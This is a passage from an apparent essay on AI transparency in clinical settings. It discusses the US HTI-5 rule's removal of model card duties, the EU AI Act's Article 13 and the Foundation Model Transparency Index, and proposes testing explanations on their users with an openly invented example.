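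In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification scheme, proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish both duties. ONC (2025) gave several reasons. Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. ONC knew of no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened, recorded or changed an item. It had predicted that the cards would help hospitals choose better tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis detection alone, but had found no research showing this improvement. Developers also complained that the duties were costly and did not bind other companies selling similar tools. ONC also wanted to comply with a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

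The evidence that nobody used the cards is weak. The report about clinical users came from an April 2025 letter by the trade association for record-software companies, whose members had to write the cards. The cards had been in use for only a few months then, and for less than a year when ONC made its proposal. A hospital committee that rejected a product after reading its card would have had little reason to announce it. Still, ONC had predicted large benefits, so it was reasonable to ask for some evidence of them.

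Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety. This fits the distinction between facts about a model and facts about an output. A psychiatrist has little reason to open a card that is identical for every patient, whereas a purchasing committee needs that information, though it may need it only once. Developers' reports that clinicians rarely used the cards are therefore better evidence that HTI-1 put the cards in front of the wrong people than that the cards are useless.

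ONC nevertheless removed the duties, which end on 28 December 2026. The final version of HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC scaled back its plans. It removed 14 of the scheme's 60 criteria after proposing to remove 34, but still dropped the cards. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group that wrote the April letter, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

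Hospitals can still use their purchase contracts to ask for the 31 items, as Nonalgorithmic advises. That may work for a large hospital group, but a small clinic with one possible supplier has little bargaining power. Developers who want their software to satisfy Criterion 4 will also still disclose some of the same information, because FDA recommends that they describe their data and tests.

No card could have told a hospital how often its own staff would disagree with a tool. Records from WISeR, the Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to review treatment requests, show how useful that information is. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and after clinicians had reviewed them the figure was 84%. If the reviewers left the AI's approvals in place, the share of the remaining requests that they approved was:

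(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 22 / 38 ≈ 58%

The figure would give any hospital reason to look more closely at the tool's refusals, though it doesn't prove that the reviewers were right. The public knows the figure only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The outpatient's clinic could similarly record how often its psychiatrists disagree with a label and what happens to those patients.

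### Article 13 and the Transparency Index

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the definition of transparency used here. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the outputs and use them properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it could become unsafe and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups and what data it needs. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the system's outputs, but Article 13 does not require every system to explain each output.

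These duties are owed to the clinic, not the patient, so the outpatient would depend on the clinic to pass on anything useful. The EU has also postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028.

Neither Article 13 nor the two American rules would give the outpatient the name of someone who can correct her label. That name is perhaps the easiest item in the table to provide, and providing it requires no knowledge of the model.

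The best-known measure of openness outside the law is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers had added indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

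The index mainly measures disclosure. A company could score 100 without any patient learning why a model gave her a label, or any clinic learning how accurate the model is on the clinic's own notes. A high score is more useful to researchers, who need to know whether a model's training data included the texts in their validation sample.

### Misplaced confidence and trade secrets

More information can also do harm. A model card could make people more willing to accept wrong advice, as reasons and citations did in the melanoma and dermatology experiments. A psychiatrist who learns that the model is 92% accurate may check its labels less carefully, even for patients on the crisis template. This is a reason to give psychiatrists different information, such as the accuracy for each template or a warning when a note resembles those on which the model often fails.

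The amount of information also matters. If the psychiatrist has to look through a year of notes to see what the model received, a missing page is easy to overlook. The software could list the missing pages first, which would take seconds to read, and put the rest behind a link. That would follow the FDA's advice on information overload.

Companies also object that transparency would expose their trade secrets, but this has little force for most items in the table. Nobody can copy a model from its version number, a list of missing notes or the name of the psychiatrist who handles complaints, and a clinic can measure accuracy on its own patients without seeing the parameters. The objection is stronger for training data, which may have cost a company a great deal to collect. A regulator could inspect the data in confidence, and the company could publish a summary of which patients they cover.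 A hospital could then judge whether its own patients resemble those in the data, but a researcher could not use the summary to find out whether a particular text was included.

### Testing an explanation on its users

Designers have mostly assumed the value of explanations, unlike that of the other items in the table. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability and found 18,254. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported a study with human participants. A search this broad will include papers on mathematical questions that need no human test, and it may have missed some human studies. Even if it missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be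 about 7%.

The people for whom an explanation is meant can provide a better standard. An explanation is adequate only if they decide, consent or challenge better with it than without it. What counts as "better" depends on the task:

- A researcher's estimates should come closer to those from careful human coding.
- A clinician should adopt more of the right advice without also accepting more of the wrong advice.
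- A patient who is asked to consent should be able to state what the label predicts and what happens if she declines, and should make a choice that fits what she values.
- A patient who challenges a label should be more likely to succeed if the label is wrong, but not if it is right.

The clinic could test the last of these with 200 invented patient files, 40 of which contain labels that are wrong because of the crisis template. Volunteers would play the patients and decide whether to object, and a psychiatrist would rule on each objection. These results are also invented:

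| What the volunteer receives | Wrong labels removed | Right labels removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label alone | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 15 points |
| The model's paragraph of reasons | 16 of 40 (40%) | 40 of 160 (25%) | 15 points |
| The result of rerunning the note on an ordinary template | 28 of 40 (70%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 65 points |

The paragraph doubles the number of wrong labels that the psychiatrist removes, and a clinic that counted only those would call it a success. But it also leads the psychiatrist to remove 32 more correct labels, so it makes people readier to object without helping them tell which labels are wrong, which only the rerun does. A good test would include another group that receives a paragraph written for a different patient with the same label. If those volunteers did just as well, the paragraph's content would not be what helped them.

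This standard is a minimum. The test must include enough cases in which the model is wrong, or any persuasive text could pass it. A traffic-light warning can also improve physicians' decisions without explaining anything. An explanation presented as the model's reason for a label must therefore be faithful as well as useful.

Some people will object that a patient deserves the truth about how others make decisions about her, whether or not it improves her choices. That is a good reason to tell the outpatient that a model was involved, but a poor one for giving her the model's paragraph, since nobody knows whether the paragraph is true.

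Developers could not test every explanation, but they could test each format once for each type of user and again after major changes. FDA already suggests that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet Criterion 4. If the clinic's paragraph of reasons failed such a test, the clinic should instead show patients the name and phone number of the psychiatrist who can remove the label.
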